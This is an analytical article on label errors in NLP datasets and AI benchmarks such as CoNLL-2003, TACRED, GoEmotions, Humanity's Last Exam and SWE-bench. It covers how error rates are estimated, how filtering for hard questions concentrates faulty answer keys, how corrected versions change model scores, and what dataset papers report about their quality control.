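CoNLL-2003, the collection of names in news reports, has been in use for over twenty years. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.1% of the items in its test portion are mislabelled, which is close to NoiseBench's figure of 5.5%. The task has fairly firm rules about what counts as a person, place or organisation, which probably helps different auditors reach similar figures.

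Estimates of the error rate in TACRED vary much more. Annotators for this dataset label how two things mentioned in a sentence are related, such as a person and their employer. According to Klie and colleagues, TACRED's creators checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. A second team estimated around 50%, and a third checked every item and found 23.9%.

Sample size explains little of the gap between these estimates, although Klie and colleagues treat it as a lesson about small samples. About 20 errors in 300 items give an interval of roughly 4% to 10%, well below 23.9%. The creators must have missed errors that the third team saw, or judged errors more leniently. The 50% figure is easier to explain because the second team's sample was not random. A team that checks mostly suspicious items will find many errors, but the error rate among those items is a poor estimate of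 the rate among the rest.

### The 30% estimate for GoEmotions

GoEmotions is a set of Reddit comments labelled with the emotions they express. Klie and colleagues report an estimate that up to 30% of its labels are wrong, without describing the audit behind it. At 30%, its error rate would be about five times that of CoNLL-2003. But emotions are far more open to interpretation than place names, so some of the 30% may be legitimate disagreement.

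How much depends on the question the auditors answered. They could have chosen an emotion themselves and counted every mismatch as an error, or they could have asked whether the published label was defensible. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and 40% of the correctly labelled comments have two equally good answers, of which the dataset publishes one. An auditor who chooses a label independently will pick the other good answer half the time. The audit will report an error rate of 28%:

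10% + 90% × 40% × 50% = 28%

An auditor who checks whether each published label is defensible will report an error rate of 10%. An auditor who counts disagreement between annotators as error would judge about two thirds of the annotations in CEI wrong, because two annotators chose the same emotion only 32.4% of the time.

A further audit could test the 30% figure. Auditors would judge whether each comment's label was defensible, without knowing whether it was the published label or one from another careful annotator. If they rejected both kinds equally often, the published labels would be no worse than a careful person's. Adding some random labels would show whether the auditors were willing to reject anything. Until someone does this, the estimate is weak evidence about how many labels are wrong. For ambiguous items, Klie and colleagues advise asking whether the label makes sense at all,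 which would avoid most of the problem.

### How choosing hard questions concentrates errors

Many recent benchmarks keep only questions that current models get wrong, because easy questions no longer distinguish between the best models. This filter also selects for questions with wrong gold labels, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

Suppose authors write 100 draft questions, five of which have wrong answers in the key. Models answer 80% of the 95 sound questions correctly, so 19 of those survive the filter. If the models never match the wrong answers, all five faulty questions survive too. The benchmark then has 24 questions, and 5 / 24 = 21% of them are wrong, although the authors made mistakes on only 5%. In general,

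share wrong after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − a))

where w is the share of drafts with a wrong key and a is the models' accuracy on sound questions. The effect grows as models improve.

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Share of kept questions with a wrong key |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

Models sometimes repeat the mistake in the answer key, which lowers these figures a little. Reviewers can lower them much more, but to bring the 21% back down to 5%, they would need to catch four of the five faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones.

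### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Models had to fail each submitted question before any person reviewed it. Out of about 70,000 attempts, some 13,000 questions passed this test. If each attempt was a separate question and 5% of them had wrong answer keys, up to 3,500 of the 13,000 (27%) could have been faulty. Experts then reviewed the questions, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

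In 2025, the research company FutureHouse used human experts and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a handful of oganesson atoms have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. The answer is defensible, but it is hard to defend as the only correct one.

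Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, and their results show how much the rule matters.

| Auditor | Questions | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE's creators | 300 from the benchmark | Experts disagreed with the answer | 15.4% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagreed with the answer | 18% |
| HLE's creators | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagreed | 25% |
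| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research contradicted the answer | 29% |

Counting a question as faulty whenever one expert objects can overstate the number of errors, because experts make mistakes on questions this hard. If three experts each wrongly dispute 10% of sound questions, independently of one another, at least one will object to 27% of the questions in a flawless benchmark. Two or more will object to under 3%. However, a rule that requires two objections can miss an error that only one expert recognises.

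In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written reasoning separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. When an error was fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and internal experts chose between them or combined them. For example, one question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer key located the damage in the reticular formation, and the experts changed this to the midbrain, where the nerve begins.

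The process confirmed 668 questions, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The confirmed share, 27%, is an underestimate of how much of the benchmark was sound. Some revisions changed only the written reasoning, which does not affect scores, and a question counted as uncertain if resolving it needed expertise or references the team did not have. Among the questions not confirmed at the first stage, uncertain answers were especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities, while in mathematics and biology the experts could usually tell whether an answer was right.

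The effect on scores gives a better idea of how many questions had faults that mattered. The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" are those where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
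| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones must make up about 26% of the total (10 / 38). The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Roughly a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault in the question or answer that the team could fix, and some of the uncertain ones probably have faults too.

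Correcting the benchmark raised every model's score but did not change their ranking, except to separate two models that had been tied. It also narrowed some gaps, such as GPT-5.2's deficit to Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 7 points to 5. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

All seven models also did better on the revised questions than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. The selection effect could explain this, because an easy question with a wrong answer key passes a filter meant for hard ones. But models also helped find and repair the faults, so some answers may have shifted towards those models tend to give. The team is affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but this does not seem to have helped Qwen3-Max, whose gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones.

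Wrong answer keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were, since a model could be 90% confident in a correct answer and still be marked wrong. In Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), each model states its confidence in its answers. For GPT-5.2, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 45 to 36 after the keys were corrected.

Zhai and colleagues also cite *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) as evidence that annotation errors can affect how models rank. That paper introduced MMLU-Redux, a re-annotated version of questions from an older exam-style benchmark. The effect on rankings varies in size. Errors in HLE lowered the models' scores by many points but hardly changed their order.

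### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

In coding benchmarks, tests often replace gold labels. SWE-bench gives a model a description of a real software problem and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. A test that rejects a correct fix has the same effect as a wrong gold label. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in 2024 released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

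OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many faults that that review missed. The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

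The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because most of the audited tasks were hard for o3. The audit found faults in about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The true share could be higher, since an audit of failures cannot find tests that are too lenient.

If those 82 tasks are unsolvable from their descriptions, a model using only the descriptions can't score much above 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, and some models were passing the faulty tests by other means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its reasoning a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the description left out. A higher score could therefore mean that a model remembered more of the published solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark,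 SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

Later in 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before they saw the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

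The engineers reported tests that let incomplete fixes pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests may help explain this. Overly strict tests lower scores and overly lenient tests raise them, so their effects can partly cancel out and leave a total that looks plausible.

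### How often projects check and report

These audits cover famous benchmarks that many people had reason to examine. For most datasets, readers have only the creators' account of what they checked. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets and rated the quality control in the 298 where people had labelled or written the data. They rated about 25% excellent, 45% sufficient and 30% subpar. The subpar papers reported no agreement, validation, inspection or error rate, and at most combined several annotations.

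Only 18% of the papers reported an error rate, and the median rate was 6%. About half reported an agreement coefficient, but 52% of the agreement figures came without interpretation. Automatic checks appeared in 11% of papers and gold questions in 9%.

Among projects that had to combine annotators' labels, 34% used a majority vote, 14% had someone decide each label by hand, and 1% used a probabilistic model. Another 46% did not clearly explain how they combined the labels, so readers of those papers can't tell whether annotators disagreed or how any disagreements were resolved.

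Klie and colleagues think their results are probably optimistic, because they drew on well-known datasets from leading conferences. One researcher did all the rating, with several rounds of rechecking, so it is unknown whether another person would have drawn the line between sufficient and subpar in the same place.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked at more recent work, covering 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025.

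| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Dataset papers usually describe who annotated the data and how much they annotated, but are much less likely to include the information readers need to judge the labels. For instance, without the annotation guidelines, an auditor can't tell whether an unexpected label breaks a rule or follows one.

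A language model extracted these figures from the papers. Its answers agreed with carefully adjudicated ones about as closely as two people's answers agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.59). People agreed less on some details, such as whether a paper had released its guidelines. The two surveys still match closely on training, which Klie and colleagues found in 18% of papers. Neither survey shows what projects did, since a team may train its annotators without mentioning it.

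In 2022, major language-technology conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear jump in reporting afterwards. Reporting had already been improving and continued to improve, but more slowly. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. Papers that use people to evaluate a model's output reported less than papers that create datasets, even though these evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

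### Correcting a dataset after release

When someone finds errors in a published dataset, the project has to correct them while keeping earlier results interpretable. The safest way is to leave the old files in place, publish the corrected ones under a new version number, and list every change. For each change, Zhai and colleagues record whether they altered the question, the answer or the reasoning, along with the type of error and a short explanation. A user who disagrees with a correction can then undo it.

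The HLE team offered rewards for reporting faulty questions and started HLE-Rolling, a version meant to change over time. Several versions are now in circulation, including FutureHouse's vetted subset and HLE-Verified, so a score such as "45% on HLE" means little unless the version is named.

Scores from different versions of a dataset are not comparable, even if every correction is right. On the corrected text-only questions, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 43.3% to 38.8%. GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original questions, so comparing that score with Claude Opus 4.5's corrected score would wrongly put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead by more than five points. Adding a fixed amount to old scores doesn't solve the problem, because the gains from correction ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

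What it takes to update an old score depends on the change.

| Change | How to update an old score |
|---|---|
| New gold label | Score the model's saved answers again |
| Item removed | Recalculate the score from saved answers to the remaining items |
| Question reworded | Run the model on the new wording |
| Item added | Run the model on the new item |

Projects that save every model answer can handle the first two cases with little effort. The other two are more difficult if a company has withdrawn the old model. Researchers can then compare models on the items that are identical in both versions, although these may be easier or harder than the rest. Running a few current models on both versions at least shows how much the corrections matter.

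Corrections can also be wrong, so a new version needs its own random audit, which should include items that nobody changed.

Some items will remain unresolved. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions, giving the reason for doubt and the kind of expert who might settle it for each one. Researchers can therefore report scores with and without these questions.
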